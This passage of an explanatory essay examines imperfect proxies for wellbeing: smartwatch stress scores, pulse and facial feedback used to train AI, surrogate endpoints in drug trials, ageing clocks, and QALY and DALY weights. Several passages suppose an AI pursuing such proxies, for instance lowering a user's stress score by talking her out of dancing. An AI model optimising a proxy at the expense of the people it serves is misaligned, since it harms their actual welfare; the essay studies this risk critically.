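*watch*(*i*, *t*) = β₀ + β₁ × [*rating*(*i*, *t*) − *usual rating*(*i*)] + other terms.

The other terms account for the student's usual rating, the time of day and differences between students. The important number is β₁, which is how much higher the watch's reading is when a student feels one point more stressed than usual.

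| Statement rated | Watch measure | Students | Change per point (β₁) | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score, 0–100 | 730 | +0.49 points | 0.026 |
| "I feel tired right now" | "Body battery", 0–100 | 781 | −1.55 points | −0.082 |
| "Last night, I slept well" | Hours of sleep | 709 | +0.33 hours | 0.26 |

Reported stress had almost no relationship with the watch's stress score. When a student went from feeling no stress to the top of the scale, the model predicted a rise of only 3 points out of 100 in the watch's score. The score rose by nearly 23 points between the morning and evening surveys, whatever the student reported. The relationship also differed between students. If β₁ follows the normal distribution the model assumes, β₁ was negative for about a third of students, meaning their watches showed slightly less stress when they felt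 more.

The watch's readings matched students' ratings of tiredness somewhat better than their ratings of stress. Garmin's "body battery" estimates a person's energy reserves, and it fell as tiredness rose, as it should. It was about 9 points lower at the top of the tiredness scale than at the bottom, compared with a fall of 38 points between morning and evening. The square of the standardised effect gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in the watch's reading that a student's rating accounts for, which is less than 0.1% for stress and about 0.7% for tiredness.

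Sleep had the strongest result, with a share of about 7%. When students rated a night's sleep one point better than usual, the watch recorded about 20 more minutes of sleep. Even a perfect sensor would not have agreed completely with the ratings, because the watch recorded how long students slept and the students rated how well they slept. An AI that aimed for longer recorded sleep could still do harm, since sleep trackers make some people anxious about their sleep.

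The weak result for stress doesn't seem to come from how the data were analyzed. Siepe and colleagues repeated the analysis with windows from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around or after each survey, and β₁ stayed between 0.17 and 0.67. But the average stress rating was only 2.43 out of 7, and the project had excluded students with moderate or severe depression, so the data contain little severe distress. A watch that can't distinguish a calm afternoon from a slightly tense one might still detect a panic attack.

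### Whether the watch measures a different kind of stress

The Garmin watch calculates its stress score from heart rate, heart-rate variability and movement, using a secret formula. Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, explains in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* that a faster heartbeat could mean the wearer is "afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused". Fried also doubts that "objective" is the right word for such data.

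A fitness device reviewer argued in TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* that headlines calling the watches useless were unfair. Garmin's score measures physiological stress, which exercise, excitement or poor sleep can raise, and Garmin did not design it to record mood. Siepe and colleagues accept much of this. One of their explanations is that "stress" has different meanings in physiology and everyday speech. They cite a study in which the same model of watch showed higher stress after a vaccination, even in people who noticed no side effects, so it may have detected a real bodily response that the wearers could not feel.

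The reply supports the watch's use as a fitness device, but it also implies a problem with using the score as an AI's target. If the score measures how hard the body is working, an assistant could lower it either by solving a problem that worries its user or by talking her out of dancing.

It is also uncertain how well the score measures physiological stress. More than half of the readings (56.7%) fell between 0 and 25, the range that Garmin labels as rest, and many were exactly 25. Siepe and colleagues suspect that the company may have adjusted the formula to avoid telling users too often that they are stressed. The self-reports have faults too, since a single question cannot cover everything people mean by stress.

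### Where the signals do better

Bodily signals follow reported stress more closely under controlled conditions. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) had 60 people do restful and mentally stressful tasks while wearing the same Garmin model and a chest strap that recorded the heart's electrical activity. The Garmin stress score differed between rest and stress, but it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt. Heart rate had the strongest link with reported stress.

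The setting probably explains much of the difference from the students' results. In the laboratory, nobody was exercising or excited about something pleasant, and the experimenters had chosen tasks that people find stressful, so a faster heart was likely to mean an unpleasant experience. In ordinary life, that link is much weaker, and an AI would have to know what the person was doing before it could interpret their heart rate.

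Combining many readings over a long period may also work better than interpreting a single moment. *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study* describes a model that used data from wearables to predict whether 187 students and 95 outpatients were depressed according to a standard questionnaire. On people whose data was not used in training, it was right 79% of the time. Its area under the curve was 0.82, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen depressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen non-depressed person 82% of the time. However, the site where a person took part was itself a strong predictor, so some of the accuracy may come from distinguishing patients from students. A model that finds people at risk also may not be able to tell whether a particular change in their lives has made them feel better.

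### Training AI on a pulse

Despite these weaknesses, researchers have used bodily signals to train AI. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) starts from the fact that a driver's body often reacts to danger before a crash. When someone is startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in the fingertip. A simulated car that learns only from crashes gets its signal too late, whereas the pulse could warn it each time it approaches a wall.

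Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view of the road. They then let a learning system drive and gave it the reward

*R* = λ*r* + (1 − λ)*p*,

where *r* is the reward for the task, such as driving fast or reaching a goal, and *p* is the predicted pulse strength. At λ = 1 only the task counts, and at λ = 0 only the pulse does.

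Mixing the two rewards worked best. With λ around 0.25, the car learned faster on all three tasks than with the task reward alone, and it began avoiding collisions sooner. It also did better than when distance to the nearest wall replaced the pulse in the reward, which suggests that the network had learned something about danger beyond that distance. When λ was low, however, the car stayed safe by barely moving.

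The experiment shows that a bodily signal can help a machine learn to avoid crashes, but it doesn't test whether the signal measures welfare. McDuff and Kapoor judged the results by speed, distance, goals reached and time without a collision. They asked the drivers once how stressful the task had been, and nobody rode in the trained car or rated its driving. The pulse was useful because danger was the main cause of arousal in the maze. Someone who enjoys fast driving might have the same weak fingertip pulse while enjoying it, and the car would learn to avoid the kind of driving they like.

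### Training AI from faces

Bill Hibbard's proposal to reinforce machines with human happiness would rely on faces as well as voices. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) studied a modest version of this idea. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a character in a Mario video game by pressing keys to approve or disapprove of what it did. People soon tire of pressing keys, so the researchers investigated whether facial expressions captured on camera could replace the key presses.

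The researchers filmed the visitors' faces and trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether a visitor had pressed the key for approval or disapproval. They told some visitors that the character would also learn from their expressions, although it learned only from the keys. They showed some visitors how their character compared with other people's. The network was right 66% of the time for visitors who were neither told about the expressions nor shown the comparison, 70% for those only told about the expressions, 73% for those only shown the comparison, and 78% for those given both. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

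Li and colleagues then retrained the characters on the recorded sessions, replacing each key press with the network's prediction. Characters trained on the most accurate predictions scored around 10, compared with around 20 for characters that received the correct approvals and disapprovals. In the other three groups, learning from faces was only slightly better than learning from random feedback.

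Here too, the network predicted feedback rather than welfare. A visitor who approves of Mario's jump may be bored, hungry or miserable, and the key press records only the approval. The network also received only clips from moments when visitors were giving feedback, so it never had to distinguish expressions about the game from unrelated ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone might smile for reasons unrelated to the character, which is one reason they did not try live training from faces.

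Visitors who expected the character to learn from their faces exaggerated their expressions, which helped the network. They were, in effect, using their expressions to send messages. This could be a good way to instruct a machine, but it makes an expression less useful as independent evidence of feeling. People who know that an AI treats their smiles as a reward can smile to encourage it, or hold back a smile to push it to do better.

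### The European rule on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power between employers and staff or schools and pupils, and partly by the science's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same shortcomings in research on facial expressions.

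The preamble doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a system that warns a lorry driver who is nodding off remains lawful. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the medical exception does not allow general monitoring of stress at work, or systems that look for burnout or depression among staff or students. On that reading, an employer could not use an AI that infers employees' stress from their watches, even to reduce that stress by adjusting their workload. The ban does not apply to an assistant that the retired teacher uses at home, although the Act classes emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools as high-risk.

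## When improving a biomarker does not improve health

A blood test can be useful without showing how a patient feels, as long as a better result leads to a longer life or less illness. Medical researchers have long experience checking whether it does, because the question arises with every drug that improves a biomarker. In several large trials, a drug or treatment plan improved the biomarker, but more patients died than in the comparison group.

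### Why trials use surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint can make a trial far smaller and faster. Suppose a drug cuts the share of patients who die during a trial from 4% to 3%. Researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the drug also lowers systolic blood pressure by 5 points, and the standard deviation among the patients is 15 points, they would need only about 140 people in each group to detect the fall, and might do so within weeks.

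Deaths also have many causes, and a blood pressure drug does not prevent deaths from cancer or accidents. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that this dilutes the effect on deaths a trial can expect to find. A biomarker close to the drug's action responds more strongly. Speed also matters to patients, since those with a fatal disease and no good treatment may die waiting for a long trial to finish.

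A small trial provides little information about safety. If 140 people take a drug that kills one patient in 500, the trial will most likely record no deaths from it. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, add that when the harm is discovered, regulators have to weigh known deaths against a benefit they have only inferred.

### Three trials that counted deaths

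After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. According to Fleming and Powers, more than a quarter of a million Americans a year were taking them for this purpose before anyone had tested whether the drugs saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. According to the trial's registry record on Veeva, the researchers first gave the drugs openly to find out who responded. Only responders entered the main comparison, in which 755 patients took one of the two drugs and 743 took a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to control, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs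 and 16 on placebo.

The researchers had selected patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed, so a failure to change the biomarker cannot explain the excess deaths. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups, so a doctor watching one patient's heart tracing and asking about symptoms would have had no reason to stop the drug. The excess deaths became visible only when patients on the drugs were compared with similar patients on placebo. The result applies to people who have had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have extended it too readily to people with other heart conditions.

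The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that changes cholesterol levels. People with more cholesterol carried in their blood by low-density lipoprotein (LDL) have more heart attacks, while people with more carried by high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have fewer. All 15,067 patients were at high risk of heart disease and took atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers LDL cholesterol. About half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%. Both changes should have lowered these patients' risk of heart attack.

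Instead, the torcetrapib group had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events and a 58% higher rate of death. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006. Earlier that week, a Pfizer executive had told investors that the company was preparing to seek approval for the drug, Patient Care reported. The absolute increase in deaths was only 0.4 percentage points over a median of 550 days, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*. A doctor with 200 patients on torcetrapib would have expected about one extra death and could not have known whether the drug caused it.

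Nobody knows for certain why those patients died. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points. *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, which makes the increase a less likely explanation. The investigators also suspected aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, because torcetrapib raised it.

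The third trial, ACCORD, compared intensive and standard treatment for type 2 diabetes. Doctors monitor the disease by measuring HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. People with higher HbA1c have more heart attacks and strokes. In *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 10,251 patients with a median HbA1c of 8.1% to intensive treatment, which aimed for less than 6.0%, or standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0–7.9%.

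Within a year, median glycated haemoglobin was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. Slightly fewer patients in the intensive group had a non-fatal heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes (352 compared with 371), a difference that could easily be chance. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the researchers ended intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years. The statistical evidence for this harm is weaker than in the other two trials. The death rate was an estimated 22% higher with intensive treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 46%.

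Few of the deaths in ACCORD were attributable to dangerously low blood sugar, according to NEJM Journal Watch, although *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports severe episodes in 16.2% of the intensive group and 5.1% of the standard group. MDedge notes that no particular drug clearly explained the excess deaths either.

Another trial, ADVANCE, suggests that the HbA1c level itself was not to blame. Among its 11,140 patients, those treated intensively also reached a median of 6.4%, but severe low blood sugar was much rarer (2.7%) and deaths did not increase. ADVANCE patients had started at 7.2% rather than 8.1%, so they needed a smaller reduction. The risks of reaching a given HbA1c can therefore depend on the patient's starting level and how doctors lower it. An AI that controls insulin would need to account for both.

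### How a better reading can fail to help

Fleming and Powers describe several causal reasons why a biomarker can mislead. In the simplest case, the biomarker is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. For example, pregnant women with HIV who have fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. A drug given late in pregnancy can raise the CD4 count, but raising it would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood causes both the low count and the infection.

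HDL cholesterol may be another biomarker of this kind. Niacin raises it, but *Assessment of the Role of Niacin in Managing Cardiovascular Disease Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found no evidence that adding niacin helps patients who already take a statin such as atorvastatin. Two later drugs of torcetrapib's type did not significantly reduce cardiovascular disease. A third, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events in a trial of 30,449 people. But *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* attributes the benefit to a fall in apolipoprotein B, a protein on LDL and similar particles, rather than to the rise in HDL.

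A biomarker can also lie on one causal path while the disease, or protection against it, depends on others. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, the first produced higher levels of two antibodies that researchers regarded as leading signs of protection, but it cut cases by 58%, compared with 85% for the second. The second vaccine probably worked better because it also triggered immune responses to two other parts of the bacterium, which the antibody tests did not cover.

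A treatment can also improve health without improving the biomarker. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have immune cells that cannot kill certain bacteria. The drug interferon gamma reduced their serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measure of bacterial killing. The researchers had seriously considered using that measure as the main endpoint, which would probably have led them to reject an effective treatment.

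Finally, the treatment may affect the patient in ways that do not involve the biomarker. Fleming and Powers think this probably happened in CAST, where the drugs would have affected the heart in some way besides suppressing the extra beats. They interpret ILLUMINATE and ACCORD similarly, although nobody has identified the harmful mechanism with certainty in any of the three trials.

Treating a biomarker as a target is most dangerous when the treatment also causes harm by a path that bypasses the biomarker, because it can then kill people while the reading improves. Changing a biomarker that lies off the causal path wastes effort but does no harm by itself. Because the harm comes from the treatment rather than the disease, researchers could understand perfectly how extra heartbeats lead to death and still not know what flecainide would do.

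### The surrogate paradox

An invented example shows how a drug can improve a biomarker that really does affect survival and still cost lives. Suppose a patient's risk of death over a year is

risk = 0.02 + 0.05 (if the heartbeat is irregular) + 0.06 (if the patient is on the drug).

In two groups of 1,000 patients, 80% of those not taking the drug have an irregular heartbeat, compared with 10% of those taking it.

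| | Irregular heartbeat | Regular heartbeat | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 800 patients, 7% risk, 56 deaths | 200 patients, 2% risk, 4 deaths | 60 |
| Drug | 100 patients, 13% risk, 13 deaths | 900 patients, 8% risk, 72 deaths | 85 |

An analyst who had records only of untreated patients would correctly find that irregular heartbeats add 5 percentage points to the risk of death. The analyst would then predict that the drug cuts deaths to 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 25 per 1,000. The true figure is 85, because the drug also causes 60 deaths per 1,000 directly. It prevents only 35 by steadying the heartbeat (0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035), so the net increase is 25. A stronger drug that eliminated irregular heartbeats would prevent 40, so with the same direct harm it would still cause more deaths than it prevented.

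Data on treated patients will still mislead an analyst who looks only at the heartbeat. Among all 2,000 patients, 7.7% of those with an irregular heartbeat die, compared with 6.9% of those with a regular one. A regular heartbeat still predicts survival, even though most people who have one have it because of a drug that raises their risk of death. Even a perfect correlation between biomarker and outcome within each group would not rule out harm, because the drug could worsen every treated patient's outcome by the same amount without changing the correlation.

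Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. One example, discussed by Fleming and Powers, is the Normal Hematocrit trial, which compared a high dose of the drug Epogen with a standard dose in 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease. These patients often have a low hematocrit, the proportion of blood that consists of red cells. Across both groups, each 10-point rise in hematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit as intended, but the rate of death or heart attack was 30% higher than with the standard dose, partly because the drug made blood clots more likely.

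### What it takes to validate a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can stand in for the true outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. The surrogate must carry information about the outcome, so that P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*). It must also capture the whole effect of the treatment:

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

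Once we know a patient's reading, knowing which treatment they had should not help us predict how they will fare. The invented heart drug fails this test. Among patients with a regular heartbeat, the risk of death is 2% without the drug and 8% with it, so the risk depends heavily on how the heartbeat became regular.

The criterion is demanding and awkward to use. To check it directly, researchers need a trial of the treatment that records the true outcome, which is the trial they hoped to avoid by using a biomarker. Fleming and Powers say that thorough knowledge of the disease and of all the treatment's effects could in theory replace the trial, but that researchers rarely have it.

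They recommend looking at many trials together. Suppose that in trial *j* a treatment changes the surrogate by α*ⱼ* and the true outcome by β*ⱼ*. Each trial then gives one point on a graph, and researchers can fit a line such as

β*ⱼ* = *a* + *b*α*ⱼ* + error.

If the points lie close to the line, a similar treatment's effect on the surrogate is a good guide to its effect on the outcome. This relationship is called trial-level correlation. Patient-level correlation is much easier to find, because it requires only that patients with better readings have better outcomes.

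According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, proposed surrogates usually predict outcomes well among individual patients, but across trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate less often predicts its effect on the outcome. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer, for example, but they may have been stronger to begin with. Doctors also act on the surrogate. If a scan shows that a tumour is growing, they may switch to another drug, which changes how long the patient lives. In either case, a reading can predict survival very well, but we still can't tell from it whether a treatment that improves the reading will extend life.

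The required strength of the trial-level correlation is partly a matter of judgement. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care treats a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. It treats the surrogate as invalid if the upper end is 0.70 or less. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) describes these thresholds and says that researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug.

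### Surrogates that have worked

Among biomarkers, blood pressure has the best record of tracking health outcomes. In June 2005, an FDA advisory committee reviewed trials involving about 500,000 patients in total. Greater reductions in systolic pressure went with greater reductions in cardiovascular events, and researchers had checked this separately for five classes of drug, including diuretics and beta blockers. A later meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants found the same pattern. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* cites this meta-analysis as an example of adequate evidence.

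Even so, in the evidence that Fleming and Powers describe, blood pressure predicted strokes very well, heart attacks and deaths less well, and heart failure poorly. The later meta-analysis did find a clear relationship with heart failure. The retired teacher's assistant therefore has fairly good evidence for lowering her pressure to prevent a stroke. That evidence would be weaker for an unfamiliar kind of drug. Aliskiren lowered blood pressure in the ALTITUDE trial, but *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease* reports that it increased the risk of stroke.

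Large trials of statins validated LDL cholesterol as a surrogate for heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In those trials, each reduction of 1 millimole per litre lowered the rate of major vascular events by about a fifth. People born with genes that keep their LDL cholesterol low also have fewer heart attacks, which is good evidence that LDL helps cause them. But torcetrapib, a drug from a different class, increased deaths even though it lowered LDL cholesterol by a quarter. Fleming and Powers use this case to warn against "bridging", which means relying on a surrogate for one class of drug when it was validated with another.

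With HIV, the surrogate is viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. In trials during the 1990s, patients whose viral load fell further and stayed down were less likely to develop AIDS or die, and deaths dropped steeply once combinations of drugs that suppress the virus came into use. Because the virus causes the disease, viral load is less likely than CD4 counts or HDL cholesterol to improve without the patient's health improving too. If regulators had insisted on counting deaths for every new HIV drug, they would have delayed treatments that kept people alive. Fleming and Powers were still cautious in 2012, ranking large and lasting falls in viral load as "reasonably likely" to predict benefit in some settings, one level below blood pressure.

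Researchers validated these biomarkers by treating many people and recording what happened to them, so the validation covers only the kinds of treatment those people received. If an AI invented a new way to lower LDL cholesterol, the validation would not cover it, however well LDL had predicted the effects of earlier treatments.

### How often later trials confirm the benefit

The famous failures could be unrepresentative, since surrogates that work as expected attract less attention. A systematic search of three leading medical journals from 1990 to 2011 found 220 cardiology trials with a surrogate as the main endpoint. The treatment improved the surrogate in 157 of them (71%). Researchers had followed up only 59 of the 220 with a trial of clinical outcomes. These later trials confirmed a positive surrogate result in 24 cases and failed to confirm one in 20.

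When someone checked a positive result, it was therefore only slightly more likely than not to hold up, and for most treatments nobody published a prominent check. The treatments that got one were not a random sample, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Negative results were more informative. The search found only three treatments that failed on the surrogate and later helped patients, so a treatment that doesn't move the biomarker is probably not worth pursuing.

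Trials with surrogate endpoints also tend to overestimate benefits. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites an analysis in which they did so by more than 40% compared with trials that measured outcomes patients care about.

Cancer medicine relies on surrogates such as tumour shrinkage and the time until a tumour grows. According to *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* (2025), 71% of American cancer drug approvals between 2006 and 2022 were based on surrogates. Some of these drugs go through accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on weaker evidence while the company runs a confirmatory trial. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) reported on 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. At least a fifth therefore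 received regular approval without showing a clinical benefit.

Some of the remaining drugs may benefit patients even though trials have not confirmed it. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that companies had withdrawn 22% of the 46 drugs, but trials of another 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years.

Cancer patients also care about quality of life, not only survival. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* (2025) examined 28 trials that supported drug approvals using surrogate endpoints. Patients on the new drug lived longer in 11 of these trials, but the difference was statistically significant in only 7. Quality of life improved in 5. It improved somewhat more often in trials designed to measure survival (12 of 39), but patients in those trials typically lived only about two months longer.

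For chronic diseases other than cancer, the main problem is missing evidence. According to Emory University, Joshua Wallach and colleagues investigated 37 surrogate markers that the FDA lists as possible main endpoints for 32 such diseases. They looked for meta-analyses of trials that compared a treatment's effect on the marker with its effect on any clinical outcome. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that they found none for 59% of the markers, and that few of the others had strong evidence.

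### What regulators accept

The FDA still uses surrogates widely and sorts them by strength of evidence. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (2026) explains that a validated surrogate can support ordinary approval, while one that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit can support accelerated approval. American law requires the agency to publish the surrogates it has relied on, and it does so in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. The table lists more than 200 markers but not the strength of the evidence for each. To fill this gap, the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* proposes that several government agencies validate surrogates together.

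According to RAPS, a society for specialists in drug regulation, Wallach's colleague Joseph Ross has suggested a simpler step. He wants the FDA to publish a summary of the evidence for each marker, or to state that there is none. He also suggests that the agency reconsider ordinary approvals based on markers for which several meta-analyses have found only weak evidence.

AJMC reports 206 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024. Of these, 50 were for diseases other than cancer, and they relied on 22 different surrogate or intermediate endpoints. Approving a drug on such an endpoint may be a reasonable risk for a rare or fatal disease, especially if the drug comes off the market when its confirmatory trial fails.

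Bodies that decide whether a health service should pay for a drug have reason to be stricter, because they must estimate how much it helps. But they also often work with little evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) examined 18 appraisals of cancer treatments by NICE, the body that advises the health service in England. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates but gave a measure of association with the final outcome for only six. Where they compared treatment effects on the surrogate with effects on the final outcome, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.95. NICE sets no minimum correlation, and many of these would probably not satisfy the German institute.

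### Biological age as a surrogate

Researchers who study ageing have an especially strong reason to look for a surrogate, because a drug that slows ageing might take decades to show its full effect. The proposed TAME trial would test whether metformin, a common diabetes drug, delays several diseases of old age. Its designers estimated that it would need 3,000 people for five years, according to *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* (2025).

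Ageing clocks could give an answer much sooner. These algorithms estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as chemical marks on DNA, proteins in the blood or a photograph of the face. Researchers hope that if a drug lowered the estimate within a year, they could infer that it would also delay disease and death. *The geroscience hypothesis* (2026) calls for standard measures of biological age that the FDA and its European counterpart would accept. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* (August 2026) describes the current measures as not fully validated for regulatory decisions.

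Ageing clocks have the same problem that Fleming and Powers describe for CD4 counts. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (2026) points out that a clock is based on a correlation between a set of biomarkers and something that changes with age, such as the risk of dying within ten years. The correlation doesn't show which biomarkers are causes of ageing and which are by-products. For example, a clock that works from photographs can use wrinkles to estimate age, but a face-lift would lower its estimate without lengthening the person's life. It is harder to tell whether a change in the chemical marks on DNA improves health, as a fall in viral load can, or only lowers the clock's estimate, as a face-lift does.

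Some trial evidence is encouraging. In the DO-HEALTH trial of older adults, omega-3 supplements slowed several of the best-tested clocks, and vitamin D and exercise added to the effect on one of them. Earlier analyses of all 2,157 participants had found that the three treatments together protected against cancer and the early stages of frailty. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* (2025) therefore presents the results as support for the idea that slowing biological ageing helps prevent disease. But omega-3 could have slowed the clocks and prevented cancer through separate mechanisms. One trial also provides very few of the points needed for a graph like the one for blood pressure.

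Until there are more such trials, *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction* (2026) recommends combining clocks with tests of what the body can do, such as walking speed, grip strength, memory and recovery after stress. Most of these tests still measure how a person's life is going only indirectly, but walking faster or remembering more is useful to a person in a way that a lower clock reading alone is not.

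## How QALYs and DALYs turn health into one number

Counting deaths shows whether a treatment keeps people alive, but not what condition it leaves them in. The retired teacher's third blood pressure drug slightly lowers her risk of a stroke but stops her from taking an afternoon walk, so an AI that decides on her behalf needs a unit that covers both effects. Health economists developed the QALY to compare treatments by their effects on both length and quality of life. Epidemiologists developed the DALY to measure how much health each disease takes from a population. Both measures require a number for how bad it is to be, for example, deaf or depressed. Researchers usually get this number by asking members of the public to compare imagined states of health.

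### From a questionnaire to a QALY

Most QALY calculations start with a short questionnaire. The EQ-5D, which NICE prefers for adults, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original 1990 version offers three answers to each question and the 2009 version offers five, according to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). On the three-level version, someone with moderate pain and moderate anxiety but no other problems has the profile 11122. The digits are only labels, so their sum is meaningless. Each of the 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles needs a weight.

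Time trade-off is a common way to find the weights. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years with the profile 11122 and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life, *x* years, until the person considers the two lives equally good. The weight is then *x*/10, so someone who thinks 7.5 healthy years are as good as ten years with pain and anxiety gives the profile a weight of 0.75.

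Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. The interviewer then offers them 10 − *x* years in that state followed by *x* years in full health, and looks for the *x* that makes this exactly as good as immediate death. Since death counts as 0 and a healthy year as 1, the weight *w* must satisfy (10 − *x*)*w* + *x* = 0, which gives

*w* = −*x*/(10 − *x*).

If it takes two healthy years to make up for eight bad ones, the weight is −0.25. But if someone needs 9.75 healthy years to make up for three bad months, the weight is −39, and a few such answers would outweigh everyone else's. In the British study behind the three-level weights, the economist Paul Dolan therefore used −*x*/10, where *x* is the number of healthy years, so that no weight could fall below −1. The worst profile, 33333, ended up at −0.594. This number depends partly on a choice made for statistical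 convenience, so it is a weak basis for deciding how much effort an AI should put into relieving extreme suffering.

The 3,395 people in that study valued only 42 of the profiles, and Dolan estimated the rest by regression. His formula starts at 1, subtracts 0.081 for any departure from full health, and then subtracts a further amount for each problem. The amount is 0.123 for moderate pain and 0.071 for moderate anxiety, so the weight of 11122 is 1 − 0.081 − 0.123 − 0.071 = 0.725.

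To get QALYs, the analyst multiplies the weight by the number of years. Ten years at 0.7 give 7 QALYs. A treatment that raises the weight to 0.9 for the same ten years brings the total to 9, adding 2 QALYs, as much as two more years in full health would.

The EQ-5D has no question about tiredness or dizziness, so the teacher's side effects count mainly through what they stop her doing. If she reports some problems with her usual activities and no other problems, her weight is 1 − 0.081 − 0.036 = 0.883, and she loses 1.17 QALYs over ten years on the third drug. Suppose the drug has a 2% chance of preventing a stroke that would take away 5 QALYs. Its expected benefit is 0.1 QALYs, so an assistant that maximised QALYs would stop the drug. That is a more sensible decision than a target of low blood pressure would produce, but it rests on an average of what strangers said in the 1990s about problems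 with "usual activities". The assistant would calculate the same loss for a woman who hated walking and was glad to give it up, if she gave the same answers.

### From deaths and illness to a DALY

A DALY is a year of healthy life lost, so the aim is to have fewer of them. For a disease in a given population,

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability.

Researchers calculate the years of life lost by adding up the remaining life expectancy at each person's age of death, taken from a standard table. They calculate the years lived with disability by multiplying the time people spend in each state by its disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death. Suppose the teacher has a stroke at 70, lives for five years with moderate physical and cognitive problems (weight 0.312), and dies at 75, when her remaining life expectancy in the table is 15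 years. Her stroke accounts for 15 + 5 × 0.312 = 16.56 DALYs.

The weight of 0.312 comes from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates the harm done by diseases around the world. For its 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). They described two imaginary people in a few plain words and asked which was healthier. This question is much easier than a time trade-off, and people with no schooling could answer it.

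The answers yield distances because people disagree more about states that are close together. If *h* is how healthy a state seems, the model is

P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(*h*ᴬ − *h*ᴮ),

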